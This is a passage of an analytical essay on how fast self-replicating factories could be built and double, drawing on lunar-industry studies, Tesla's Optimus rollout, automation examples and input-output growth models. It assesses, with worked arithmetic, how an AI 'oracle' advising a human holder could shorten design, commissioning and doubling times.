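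Chips are the last parts to be made on the Moon. The third generation of machines builds its own circuit boards and simple components, which make up 90% of its electronics. The fourth generation builds dust-free laboratories and lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the share rises to 95%. It reaches 99% in the fifth generation and 100% in the sixth. The first lunar chips would be less advanced than those from Earth. One chip plant could supply the whole lunar industry, so each group of machines would not need its own.

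In the slower version of the plan, rockets land only 12 tons on the Moon over about 20 years. The plan keeps the total mass of the machines near 100 tons until they can make everything, so that imports stay small while the industry still needs them. By the end of that period, there are 156 tons of equipment and 60 robots. A faster version lands 41 tons and ends with as much as 40,000 tons of equipment and 100,000 robots. Metzger and colleagues found that if chips were never made on the Moon, the chips alone would become too expensive to launch within a few decades.

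These results come from a spreadsheet, and Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough. They assume the rising share of local electronics, so the model does not show that robots can build a lithography machine on the Moon. It also leaves out the cost of developing the equipment and paying the remote operators. The model's main cases assume that printers make 0.5 kg of parts an hour, but commercial printers managed 0.10 to 0.15 kg, and at that speed a generation could take ten years. Metzger and colleagues suggest casting most parts in printed moulds, which should be much faster. When the model assumed that robots worked at a third of the expected speed, the landed mass rose to about 83 tons.

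Laboratory work has since covered some of the early steps. Ellery (2025), in *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon*, reported making aluminium wire for 3D printing from simulated lunar soil. His group used magnets to concentrate the aluminium-bearing mineral, then treated it twice with hydrochloric acid to produce aluminium oxide. They passed an electric current through the oxide in a bath of molten calcium chloride, a by-product of the acid treatment. The process wastes little, but it produces only one metal, and people carried it out in a laboratory on Earth. The acid also needs chlorine, which is even scarcer in lunar soil than fluorine.

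No one has yet built a factory on the Moon. In August 2026, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* (Kovac, 2026) reported that Musk had promised investors lunar factories with mostly robotic workers "faster than you think". NASA was aiming to complete a permanent lunar base by 2032. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, considers pilot plants that use local materials a credible goal for the next 10 to 20 years, with steady investment. He expects an industry that can renew most of its own equipment to take decades more. In his example, ten years of deliveries from Earth total 1,000 tons without a pilot plant, and still total 419 tons with one that makes 100 tons a year.

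An oracle could speed up the design work, such as listing a million parts, checking that the factory can make each of them, and finding a simpler way to make chips. Someone would still have to build the equipment and test whether it worked.

### A factory that can buy what it lacks

Raw materials are a much smaller problem on Earth than on the Moon. Copper ore commonly contains at least half a per cent copper, several hundred times the concentration in lunar soil. Air and water supply nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen, and carbon is plentiful. The factory can also order a missing bearing or chemical from a catalogue.

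A factory on Earth also avoids launch costs. Metzger and colleagues put the price of reaching low Earth orbit at about $10,000 per kilogram, and each kilogram delivered to the Moon requires about four in orbit, so imports to the Moon would cost at least $40,000 per kilogram before counting the rest of the journey. On Earth, the price of an imported part matters much more than its weight. Since chips and precision instruments cost far more per kilogram than steel beams, a factory that makes 95% of its own weight could still spend most of its budget on the other 5%.

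Imports still have to double whenever the factory doubles. Its suppliers would have to expand at the same pace, but they rely on human labour and take years to build a new plant. A stockpile would have to be about twice as large to allow one more doubling. If every 100 tons of machinery contains one ton of chips, a reserve of 1,023 tons is enough for a 100-ton seed factory to double ten times, but the eleventh doubling would take another 1,024 tons.

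Buying parts also brings back some of the execution limits that the holder wanted to escape. The holder has to earn or borrow money for each order. Large orders reveal how fast the factory is growing, which makes secrecy difficult. A supplier can refuse to sell, and a government can forbid the sale, so whoever controls a few essential parts has some control over the factory.

The holder could reduce this dependence gradually. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that a machine industry in space could import precision parts for a long time while gradually making more of them itself. The same approach would work on Earth, where the growing system could be a network of specialised plants, including existing ones the holder buys or controls. Closure would then depend on what the whole network can make, so a large industrial state, which already has steelworks, chemical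 plants and toolmakers within its borders, would start much closer to it than a company with one robot factory.

How much the factory must make for itself depends on its purpose. A holder who only wants more output can keep buying chips for as long as suppliers can deliver them, but one who expects those suppliers to become enemies would need a chip plant and the industries that make its machines and chemicals.

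## From a design to the first working factory

An oracle could describe a seed factory in complete detail, but people would still have to build it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that robots will multiply quickly once AI can do human cognitive work, but he accepts that the necessary factories and machines do not exist yet. The builders have to write a specification, simulate it, test prototypes, sign contracts with suppliers, build the plant, start it up and fix its faults. Then they have to test whether it can copy itself without their help.

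### Specification and simulation

A specification gives the dimensions, material and permitted error of every part, along with assembly instructions, control software and tests. Since a specification consists of text, code and drawings, the oracle can supply nearly all of it. A fast AI might need only days to write the kind of parts list that NASA's team never wrote.

But the oracle also needs measurements from the site. The design of the foundations depends on how much weight the ground can bear, and the design of the chemical plant depends on the impurities in the local ore. If the holder already owns machine tools, the permitted errors depend on how accurately those tools still cut after years of wear. The oracle can list the measurements it needs, but surveyors and technicians have to take them. The holder also has to decide how much to spend and which parts to buy.

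The oracle can also write a computer model of the factory, so that engineers find collisions, queues and shortages before anyone orders steel. Such a model works well where engineers already understand the physics, as with beams and circuits, but is less reliable on wear and on contact with soft or slippery materials. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a humanoid robot separating two pieces of fabric. The robot distorts the cloth if it uses too much force and can't grip it if it uses too little.

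Tesla trains Optimus, the humanoid robot it is developing, on human data and then has it practise both in simulation and in the real world, according to 胡 (2026), in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for this practice, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. A more capable AI might learn the same skills from far fewer robots, but it would probably still need some.

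### Prototypes and suppliers

Engineers build prototypes to find out where the model is wrong. The oracle can design the tests and interpret the results, but people have to cut the metal, assemble the parts and attach the sensors.

Some tests take a long time however clever the AI is. Suppose a robot's gears have to last 20,000 hours (about 2.3 years of continuous use). A test rig that wears them out five times as fast still takes five and a half months, and testing a hundred gears side by side does not shorten the wait. If the gears fail near the end, the engineers have to change the design and start the test again. Lambert reports that Tesla's engineers still doubt the reliability of Optimus's custom gears, and that Elon Musk, the company's head, wants to be sure the robot won't wear out after a month of use.

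The next step is to order parts and machinery. The oracle can find suppliers, compare their bids and draft the contracts. The holder has to sign and pay, and each supplier has to agree and have the capacity to deliver.

The first factory is much harder to build if it needs new kinds of parts. On a Tesla earnings call, Musk said Optimus would be the company's hardest product to scale up because everything in it is new. When Tesla began making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers. Optimus had no supply chain, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself.

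Musk said that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that the weakest link in its supply chain would determine output, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. If each part independently had a 99.99% chance of being in stock on a given day, all 10,000 would be in stock on only about 37% of days. If the chance were 99.9%, they would all be in stock on only about one day in 22,000.

The holder could ask the oracle for a design that uses standard parts wherever possible. This would get the first factory working sooner, but the holder would have to replace more imports later to reach closure.

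Competition from other buyers may also delay the first factory. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers once AI can run robots well, which would make physical goods more expensive in the short run. A holder who starts before this boom would get machinery and workers sooner and at lower prices.

### Construction and start-up

During construction, the oracle can plan the work, write instructions for each crew and prepare permit applications, but officials have to grant the permits, and crews have to pour the concrete and install the machines. In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar think that determined people can build a very ambitious factory in less than a year, although haste raises the cost.

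Mines take longer to develop. A commenter on Forethought's note cited averages of more than ten years from exploration to a feasibility study, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction and start-up. One of the note's authors then asked how much of this was bureaucracy, and how much faster the work could go with ten times the money and crews working day and night. The first factory could avoid this delay by buying metal from existing mines.

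Once the equipment is in place, staff commission it by switching on, checking and calibrating each machine, and then running the machines together. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator in July, lists plants at every stage from design to regular production.

| Stage | What people are doing | Tesla project at this stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
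| Design development | Settling the design | Roadster sports car |
| Construction | Building the plant and installing its tools | Optimus lines in California and Texas |
| Commissioning | Starting and testing the equipment | Semi truck factory in Nevada |
| Early ramp | Raising output towards the planned rate | Lithium refinery in Texas |
| Production | Running the plant regularly | Model 3 and Model Y car lines |

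Tesla warns in the same filing that installed capacity differs from the current production rate. Equipment breaks down, components run short, and new limits may appear as a line approaches full speed. The company had installed capacity for more than 2.1 million Model 3 and Model Y cars a year, but made 442,936 of them in the second quarter, at most 83% of that rate. It also had capacity for more than 125,000 Cybertrucks a year, or about 31,000 a quarter, but made only 8,822 vehicles of all models other than the Model 3 and Model Y. Weak demand may explain part of that gap. Tesla said a shortage of battery packs was the main limit on its car production as a whole.

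The Optimus line in Fremont, California, gives an idea of how long these stages take. Musk announced at the start of 2026 that Tesla would gradually stop making two car models there and use the space for robots. By July the company had removed the old lines and was installing new ones, and in October it reported its first production-quality robots. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Tesla had by then installed most of a line designed for a million robots a year. Musk expected it to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate.

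Even an experienced manufacturer using an existing building would therefore need nearly two years, at best, to go from announcement to full output. A seed factory would have to make many more kinds of product than just robots. An oracle might shorten the work by settling the design before construction, whereas Tesla is still changing parts of Optimus as it starts production.

### Why a sound design still needs many rounds of trial

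Workers at an established plant rely on tacit knowledge, which is skill they can use but can't fully put into words. A machinist can hear that a cutter is getting dull, and a technician knows how hard to press a seal into place. An AI that learned mainly from text would lack much of this knowledge. Davidson and Hadshar point out that documents and computer recordings contain plenty of data on office work, but data on physical tasks is expensive to gather.

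At a new plant, some of the necessary knowledge doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody can know that one casting warps if it cools near the loading door until the staff run the line, notice the bad parts and trace the cause. They can send the oracle photographs, sensor readings and descriptions, and it can suggest explanations, but the staff have to test each one with another trial.

If a product passes through 50 workstations and each does its job correctly 99% of the time, only about 61% of products come out right. To get 95% right, every station has to succeed 99.9% of the time. Early faults can also hide later ones, since a problem at the fortieth station may not show until the first 39 work well enough to keep that station busy.

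Suppose the staff need 30 two-week rounds of changes to reach an acceptable rate. In each round, they spend four days finding the cause of a fault and ten days making a new tool, fitting it and running the line again. This takes 420 days. If the oracle finds every cause immediately, the total falls to 300 days. If better diagnosis also halves the number of rounds, it falls to 150. Further improvement would have to come from faster toolmaking.

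Each human apprentice has to practise, but once one robot has learned to fit a seal, engineers can load the same software into every robot of that design. Much of the learning would therefore happen only once, in the first factory. Each later factory would still have to calibrate its machines and deal with differences in its site and materials.

### The first copy without help

A plant that reliably makes robots may still be unable to replicate itself. To test this, the staff have to let the system make a second complete set of machines on its own and record every time someone has to help. The oracle can write the test procedure and study the records. The test takes at least as long as one round of copying, which Forethought tentatively estimates at about a year, and a failure halfway through could add months.

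The second set of machines also has to be as good as the first. If each generation of machines made errors 5% larger than the last, the errors would be 63% larger after ten generations, and parts that used to fit might jam. Toolmakers prevent such drift by checking their work against accurate gauges, so the system would have to make or import these as well. A convincing test of self-replication would include the second factory building a third.

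### People working under detailed AI instruction

The holder could get useful work from the oracle's advice long before robots can do all this. Davidson and Hadshar imagine manual workers carrying phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones. An AI follows what each worker is doing and gives specific advice in real time. It also looks for ways to improve whole factories and coordinates large projects, adjusting the plan as work proceeds. An oracle could take this role if workers kept sending it questions and data, although people would then be following its answers almost continuously.

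This arrangement needs better AI but not better robots, so Davidson and Hadshar expect it to come before fully automated factories. They multiply three gains to estimate a tenfold rise in physical output within a few years.

| Source of the increase | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2x | The very best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
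| Better-run firms | About 3x | Firms two standard deviations above the average, roughly the top 2%, are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| More manual workers | About 2x | Davidson and Hadshar's own guess at how many people would move from office work |
| Combined | About 10x | The three multiply to 12 |

With the same doubling of the workforce, the increase is about fivefold using the low ends of the ranges for workers and firms, and about fifteenfold using the high ends.

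The two productivity figures may also overlap. Top firms do well partly because they hire better workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the improvement twice. Top firms may also have better machines, which advice can't provide quickly. Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for this by comparing the average firm with a firm two standard deviations above it, while they use three standard deviations for workers. The third factor has the least support, because twice as many manual workers would need more tools, vehicles and workshops to produce twice as much.

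Steelworks and chemical plants already run day and night, so better instructions won't get much more out of the same equipment. Repair, maintenance and construction could gain more, because workers there often wait for parts or for one another.

The estimate may also be too low. Its figure for the best workers assumes that productivity is normally distributed, so extreme performers are rare. A commenter on Forethought's note objected that real differences may be much larger, in which case bringing everyone close to the best would raise output further. The estimate also relies largely on US data, and poorly equipped or badly managed firms elsewhere might gain more. Davidson and Hadshar add that an AI might help people work better than anyone does today.

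A tenfold rise in an economy's output would not make one project ten times as fast. A holder who can already hire a crew would benefit little from more manual workers, and the rest of the gain would help mainly by reducing mistakes and waiting. Gears would still need months of testing. But AI instruction could remove much of the skill shortage, since a holder could train ordinary workers to build and commission machines that only a few specialists would otherwise understand.

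### How much of a factory runs without people now

A lights-out factory can run for long periods with nobody on the production floor. In *探访“黑灯工厂”*, Xinhua reporters 武 and 洪 (2026) describe visiting one at Shenyang Machine Tool, a Chinese maker of metal-cutting machines. At ten at night they saw almost no one. Driverless carts brought workpieces to more than ten large machining centres, and robot arms put the pieces in position. The company has converted three workshops in this way.

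This is one of the closest existing cases to machines making machines, but the reporters describe only the machining of parts, not the whole process of building a machine tool from raw materials. A workshop manager said that one worker used to look after one or two machines and load them by hand, and that production efficiency had since risen by 50%. That gain is useful to a factory owner, but it is far from eliminating human labour.

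武 and 洪 also describe an ore-processing plant in the Ansteel group where robots inspect and clean the site and automatic equipment turns the raw material into the finished product. The production floor may be empty, but staff still run the whole process from a control centre two kilometres away.

Zitz (2026), in *Automation And Robotics Will Not Solve Your Workforce Problem*, argues that automation moves the demand for labour from machine operators to skilled technicians and trainers. These workers would be the hardest to replace in a self-replicating factory, because repairs vary much more than routine production.

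Humanoid robots could in principle do such varied work, but few companies have shown that their robots can do it regularly. According to Electrek, Musk predicted in January 2025 that Tesla would build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year. Tesla missed the target, and in January 2026 Musk admitted that none of the robots was doing useful work in its factories. By October the company was making production-quality robots, but it did not disclose how many. The first ones would practise and collect training data, and Musk expected deliveries to other companies to start around the end of 2027.

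Other companies are planning larger trials. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports an agreement to put robots into warehouses over four years if trials succeed. Executives at the Chinese robot maker Agibot say 2026 is the year the industry moves from validating the technology to using it at scale, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Neither this plan nor Agibot's forecast is evidence of regular production.

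In one of the few tests with measured results, the robot company Figure tried its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes, on tasks such as folding towels and making beds. The robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour succeeded in only 9%, so the technology is improving quickly. Robots should do better in a factory, which is more orderly than a home and can be designed around parts that are easy to grip, but a factory also needs a far higher success rate.

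Suppose a seed factory carries out 100,000 handling operations a day and one person can correct 50 failures a day. The number of people needed, both at the start and after ten doublings, then depends on the success rate of those operations.

| Operations that succeed | Failures a day | People needed at the start | People needed after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,000 | 20 | 20,480 |
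| 99.9% | 100 | 2 | 2,048 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 0.2 | 205 |
| 99.999% | 1 | 0.02 | 20 |

At that success rate, the holder would eventually have to recruit more than 20,000 people, even though twenty seems very few for a whole factory. The holder would need fewer if the robots could correct most of one another's failures.

Tesla's engineers regard the hand as one of the hardest parts of a humanoid robot to design, because the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but durable enough to survive constant wear. Musk noted that a robot's skin, unlike a human's, does not heal.

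Binder argues that the main bottleneck has been the lack of a competent controller, not hardware. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have used remote manipulators on radioactive material since the late 1940s. Amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks. Once AI provides a competent controller, he thinks designers can fix tools directly to robot arms instead of imitating fingers.

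Binder is probably right that a seed factory would not need perfect humanoids. Its designer could use ordinary arms for most production and choose parts that suit them. Durability would still be a problem, because better control can reduce wear but not prevent it. The cases he cites all had a person in charge, so they show that machines can do the work under human control, but not that an AI can yet control them as well as a person can.

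### Whether the first factory removes the need for people

The case for self-replication assumes that later copies need almost no human labour. In the earlier invented example, people spend 50,000 person-years on the first factory. If each later copy takes 1% as much labour, a thousand copies take 500,000 person-years, ten times the original effort. That is still a hundredth of the labour needed to build them all by hand, but the holder would have to employ a large workforce. The first factory accounts for most of the labour only if the share falls well below 0.1%.

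Binder argues that a few remaining human tasks would matter little to a whole economy. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold, or a little more than four doublings, before it needed more workers, because everyone whose job disappeared could move to the remaining tasks. But a single holder can't reassign a country's workers and would have to hire them.

A holder also needs money early. Tesla's operations brought in $4.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but it invested $5.8 billion across all its projects, more than twice as much as a year before. It had no separate income from Optimus. A holder with less money than Tesla would have to borrow, find partners or sell some of the first factory's products, which would leave less capacity for copying.

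Cooperation also matters most at this stage. Until the first copy is built, the holder has one site, many suppliers and no spare factory, so a refused permit or a strike could stop all work. A state that acts as holder could grant its own permits and order its own companies to help, but it could not shorten the time needed to find out how quickly gears wear out.

The site and the workforce would be hard to hide, but the project would not have to look unusual. Several companies are already building robot factories and announcing their plans to investors, so an outsider might have trouble telling a self-replicating factory from theirs until it starts to copy itself.

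## How fast a fully automated industry could double

If the first factory can build a second without human help, the holder needs to know how long each doubling takes. Nobody has run such a factory, but we can estimate the time without guessing about future inventions, because governments already record how much equipment each industry owns and how much it produces in a year. If a year's output is worth as much as the equipment, and all of it could serve as new equipment, the industry could build a second set in a year.

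### Two rough estimates

In their 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar compared American manufacturing's value added in 2022 (the value of its output minus the materials and services it bought) with its physical capital. They give these as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion, but both figures should be in trillions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* series shows $124.5 billion of spending on new manufacturing buildings in 2022 alone, 23 times the figure they give for all manufacturing capital. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces the bureau's figures on capital, lists $458 billion for the construction industry by itself. The error doesn't affect their estimate, which uses only the ratio of the two numbers.

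Manufacturers take about 2.1 years (5.4/2.6) to produce as much value as their capital is worth. (The note's summary table inverts this division, but its worked example does it correctly.) If new equipment is put to use as soon as it is finished, capital compounds at 48% a year (2.6/5.4) and doubles in about 1.4 years (0.693/0.48). Neither estimate accounts for equipment wearing out.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust their two-year estimate for factors the ratio leaves out. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and human labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of making physical capital. But automated factories can run day and night, and capable AI management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is about a year or less.

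The ratio is also crude because much of what manufacturers make is food, medicine and furniture, which can't do the work of machinery such as lathes. The $5.4 trillion also excludes the capital of the mines, power stations and railways that manufacturers depend on.

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how soon a robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as much work, and they double that because an AI would direct it as well as the best workers direct themselves. The robot's work is then worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

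Davidson and Hadshar do not believe the five-month estimate, because the price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory, which the maker spreads over perhaps ten years of production. To double the number of robots in one year, makers would have to build a whole new factory for that year's robots, and the charge per robot would be ten times as high. With a doubling time of two years, the charge would be five times as high, and each robot would have earned $480,000 by then, roughly enough to cover the higher cost. This raises the estimate to one or two years. Removing the cost of human office work, which might be half the price of a robot, lowers it to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the comparison of output with capital.

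Binder gets a much shorter payback from similar reasoning. He values the robot's work at $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, or about $260,000, and assumes that mass production cuts the robot's cost to $30,000. The robot would then pay for itself in six weeks.

Payback time, which is how long a robot takes to earn back its purchase price at today's wages, is a poor guide to doubling time. Earnings can't be turned into more robots without foundries, motor plants and power stations, which all have to double too. Wages would also fall as the robots multiplied. A better estimate has to trace the materials and machines through every industry that helps produce them.

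### A worked example with two industries

In the 1930s, the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product, such as the ore, electricity and machining that go into aluminium. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points.

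Von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying automaton, worked out how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) sets out the idea for a closed economy with a fixed list of production methods. For any mix of those methods, each good has a ratio of total output to total input, and the good with the lowest ratio limits growth. The best mix makes that lowest ratio as high as possible, and the resulting growth rate is called the von Neumann growth rate. If that ratio is still below 1, the economy shrinks.

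An invented economy with two industries shows how the calculation works:

- A machine in a steelworks makes 10 tons of steel a year.
- A machine in a machine shop makes one new machine a year and uses up 5 tons of steel.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Let x be the number of new machines built each year. The shops need x machines to build them and use 5x tons of steel. The steelworks need 0.5x machines to make that steel, so the economy needs 1.5x machines in all. A stock of K machines can therefore build K/1.5, or 0.667K, new ones a year. A tenth of the stock wears out each year, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.667 − 0.1 = 0.567 a year and doubles in 0.693/0.567, or about 1.2 years.

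This works only if the machines are in the right places. The table starts with 300 machines and divides them in three ways.

| Machines in shops | Machines in steelworks | Steel made (tons) | New machines | Worn out | Net growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50 | 500 | 100 | 30 | 23% |
| 200 | 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 30 | 57% |
| 150 | 150 | 1,500 | 150 | 30 | 40% |

If there are too few steelworks, most of the shops stand idle for lack of steel, while too many steelworks leave unused steel piling up. In the middle row, both industries can keep growing at the same rate for ever. Results in economics called turnpike theorems show that the best long-run plan stays close to this balanced path. An economy with the wrong mix should correct it first, much as a driver on a long journey goes out of the way to reach a motorway. Today's economy is far from the right mix, so its first doublings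 would be slower.

The same bookkeeping works for any number of industries. If x is the list of outputs, the balance is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here A gives the goods that each industry uses up per unit of output, D the equipment it must replace, and B the equipment and buildings it must hold. The last term is the new capital an economy needs to grow at rate g. In the example, the equation for steel is s = 5m, and the equation for machines is m = (0.1 + g)(0.1s + m). Substituting the first into the second gives 1 = 1.5(0.1 + g), so g is again 0.567. An economy with hundreds of industries has hundreds of such equations, and a computer finds the g and the mix of outputs that satisfy them all.

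### The American economy as a self-copying factory

Binder did this calculation for the United States in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series he published in 2026. He used the government's 2017 tables, the most recent detailed set, which let him separate 398 industries. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out, typically 10 to 20% a year for equipment and 2 to 4% for buildings. He added the public roads, water systems and power plants that private industry also relies on, which raised the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. He then set trade and household consumption to zero, so that everything the economy makes goes back into production.

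This version still treats labour as free. To put a price on it, Binder adds an industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres. A full-time worker is on duty for 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so a $30,000 robot working round the clock replaces about four workers. For the computing, he uses Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a thousand trillion operations a second is plausibly enough to match a human brain. An eight-chip server performs about 30 times as many operations a second, so, also running round the clock, it can replace 130 workers. With its share of the building, cooling and networking, the server costs $425,000, or about $3,300 per worker replaced.

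| How hard the equipment works | Growth rate with free labour | Growth rate with robots and computing priced | Doubling time with both priced |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the US today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 15 months |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 12 months |
| Round the clock, with normal stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Every hour of every week, with no stops | 1.38 | 1.26 | 6.6 months |

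Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows, because robots can change tools and make repairs faster than human crews but hot equipment still has to cool. For most later comparisons he uses 0.79 a year, which means doubling in under 11 months.

Longer working hours raise growth substantially because they get more output from the same capital. If the machines in the two-industry example ran twice as long each week, the economy would need only 0.75 machines to build one new machine a year, and growth would rise from 0.57 to 1/0.75 − 0.1, or 1.23. Like Binder's main figures, this assumes that machines wear out with time and not with use. If wear rose in proportion to output, his rate of 0.79 would fall by about 0.025, and the rate for equipment that runs continuously would fall by about 0.09.

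In an economy growing this fast, machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with 1.1% in the United States now. Construction's share would rise from 4.7% to nearly 20%, and metal production's from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robots would account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%, because most of the capital would still be buildings and ordinary machines.

The equipment behind these numbers already exists, yet the actual economy takes decades to double. Binder attributes this to Americans consuming about four-fifths of what they produce and using most of the rest to replace worn-out capital. They have little reason to invest more, because extra factories would have no workers.

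Other rich countries give similar results. Binder ran a coarser calculation, with 45 industries and free labour, for 18 countries. He left out Ireland, because multinationals inflate its measured output by shifting profits there, and the United Kingdom, because its capital figures looked unreliable. The average growth rate of the other 16 was 0.54 a year, the same as the United States on that method. Germany was slowest at 0.39, which is a doubling in 1.8 years, and France was fastest at 0.68.

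Binder's result also agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of a year, but the two estimates are not independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Both compare output with capital and draw on the same government data, so an error in that comparison would affect both. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the comparison, and Arnscheidt also did early work for Binder's series.

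### An AI that can already do all the work

Every figure in the table assumes that AI can replace every worker. In a reply to a reader, Binder, who posts as djbinder, explained that he assumes the research needed to create AI and robotic workers is finished and that their computing costs are comparable to those of a human brain. If AI workers needed a thousand times as much computing, he wrote, the cost could slow growth considerably, though he expects such costs to fall quickly.

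Economists who forecast slower growth mostly reject this starting point. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, studied how automation has raised output in important parts of the US economy. They found that the productivity of machines on individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people, so a task starts to improve faster once a machine takes it over. But production is a chain of tasks, and the ones people still do become its weak links. Even cheap and excellent machines add little to total output when production is held up by the need for a human inspector or electrician.

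Binder doesn't dispute the logic of weak links, but his calculation describes an economy that has none left. He argues that a forecast of slow growth is really a forecast that full automation won't happen. That seems right, so his 0.79 applies only to how fast factories could multiply once robots can do everything. It is no evidence that robots soon will. The humanoid robots of 2026 were still practising basic handling and were a long way from full automation.

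The calculation also describes a whole economy, which a holder may not have. Halving every number in the two-industry example leaves the growth rate unchanged, so in principle a small system can double as fast as a large one. But a chip plant has a minimum workable size, so a holder with a small system would have to buy chips from outside and could grow only as fast as its suppliers allow.

### Expensive robots, poor ore and cleaner power

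Binder repeated the calculation with costs that might slow the economy down. Each case below assumes round-the-clock operation and changes one thing.

| Case | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Metal and mineral ores get poorer | about 0.77 | 11 months |
| Oil and gas need five times as much equipment | 0.58 | 14 months |
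| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar power with four hours of batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |

In the table in Binder's August 2026 essay, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips cuts growth by more than 40%, which doesn't support his claim that such a rise would not affect growth significantly. Ten doublings would take about fifteen years instead of about nine. Costs could be that high. The tenfold case puts the price of a robot at $300,000, and Binder says that humanoids, built in small numbers, currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands. For computing, Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase doesn't reach the top of it.

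Poorer ore matters much less. The decline is clearest in copper, whose average ore grade fell from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use in buildings and equipment, so doubling the stock of capital means mining about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. Binder estimates that the last ore needed for an economy five times as large would contain about 0.25% copper, and that mines would need twice as much equipment per ton of metal.

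If industry grew to ten times today's size, the grade of copper ore would approach 0.1%. Below roughly that grade, copper no longer forms grains that a mill can separate, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Long before then, manufacturers could switch much of their wiring to aluminium, which is plentiful. Iron hardly gets harder to mine. Since metal mining is a small part of the economy, even a large increase in its cost lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02.

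Robots in particular use some metals that are hard to obtain. Strong motor magnets that have to withstand heat contain dysprosium, which occurs mixed with other rare earths, so getting enough of it could mean mining and processing 50 to 100 times its mass in unwanted material. Motors without rare earths exist, but they perform less well.

Oil is a more serious problem, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would do catastrophic damage to the climate. An economy running on solar or nuclear power instead would take about a year and a half to double at projected 2030 costs. The solar figure is too favourable for factories that never stop, as Binder has accepted, because it is based on four hours of storage, which can't power them through the night. Better energy technology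 could narrow the gap.

### The time it takes to build

There is a delay, called the construction lag, between committing resources to new equipment and that equipment starting to produce. So far we have left it out by assuming that every new machine and building starts work as soon as it is finished. But steel beams in a half-built factory produce nothing, and in a fast-growing economy the output lost during the delay is worth far more than the interest on a loan.

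Take an economy with only one kind of capital. Each unit of it produces r units of new capital a year, but that output enters service only after a delay of L years. The capital that starts work today is therefore the output of the smaller stock that existed L years ago. If K(t) is the stock at time t, then

dK/dt = r·K(t − L)

With steady growth at rate g, the stock L years ago was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). Substituting K = e^(gt) gives

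g = r·e^(−gL)

Since g appears on both sides of the equation, we can find it quickly by guessing a value, calculating the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. If r is 1 a year and L is half a year, a first guess of g = 1 gives 0.61. Repeating the calculation gives 0.74, 0.69 and 0.71, and the results settle at about 0.70. At that rate the capital takes almost a year to double, compared with a little over eight months without the delay.

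The next table gives g for other values of r and L.

| Yearly output per unit of capital (r) | No delay | Half a year | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.71 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

Making equipment four times as productive would make the economy grow four times as fast if new equipment could be built instantly, but less than twice as fast if construction takes two years. Someone who already has productive machines may therefore gain more from building them faster than from improving them further.

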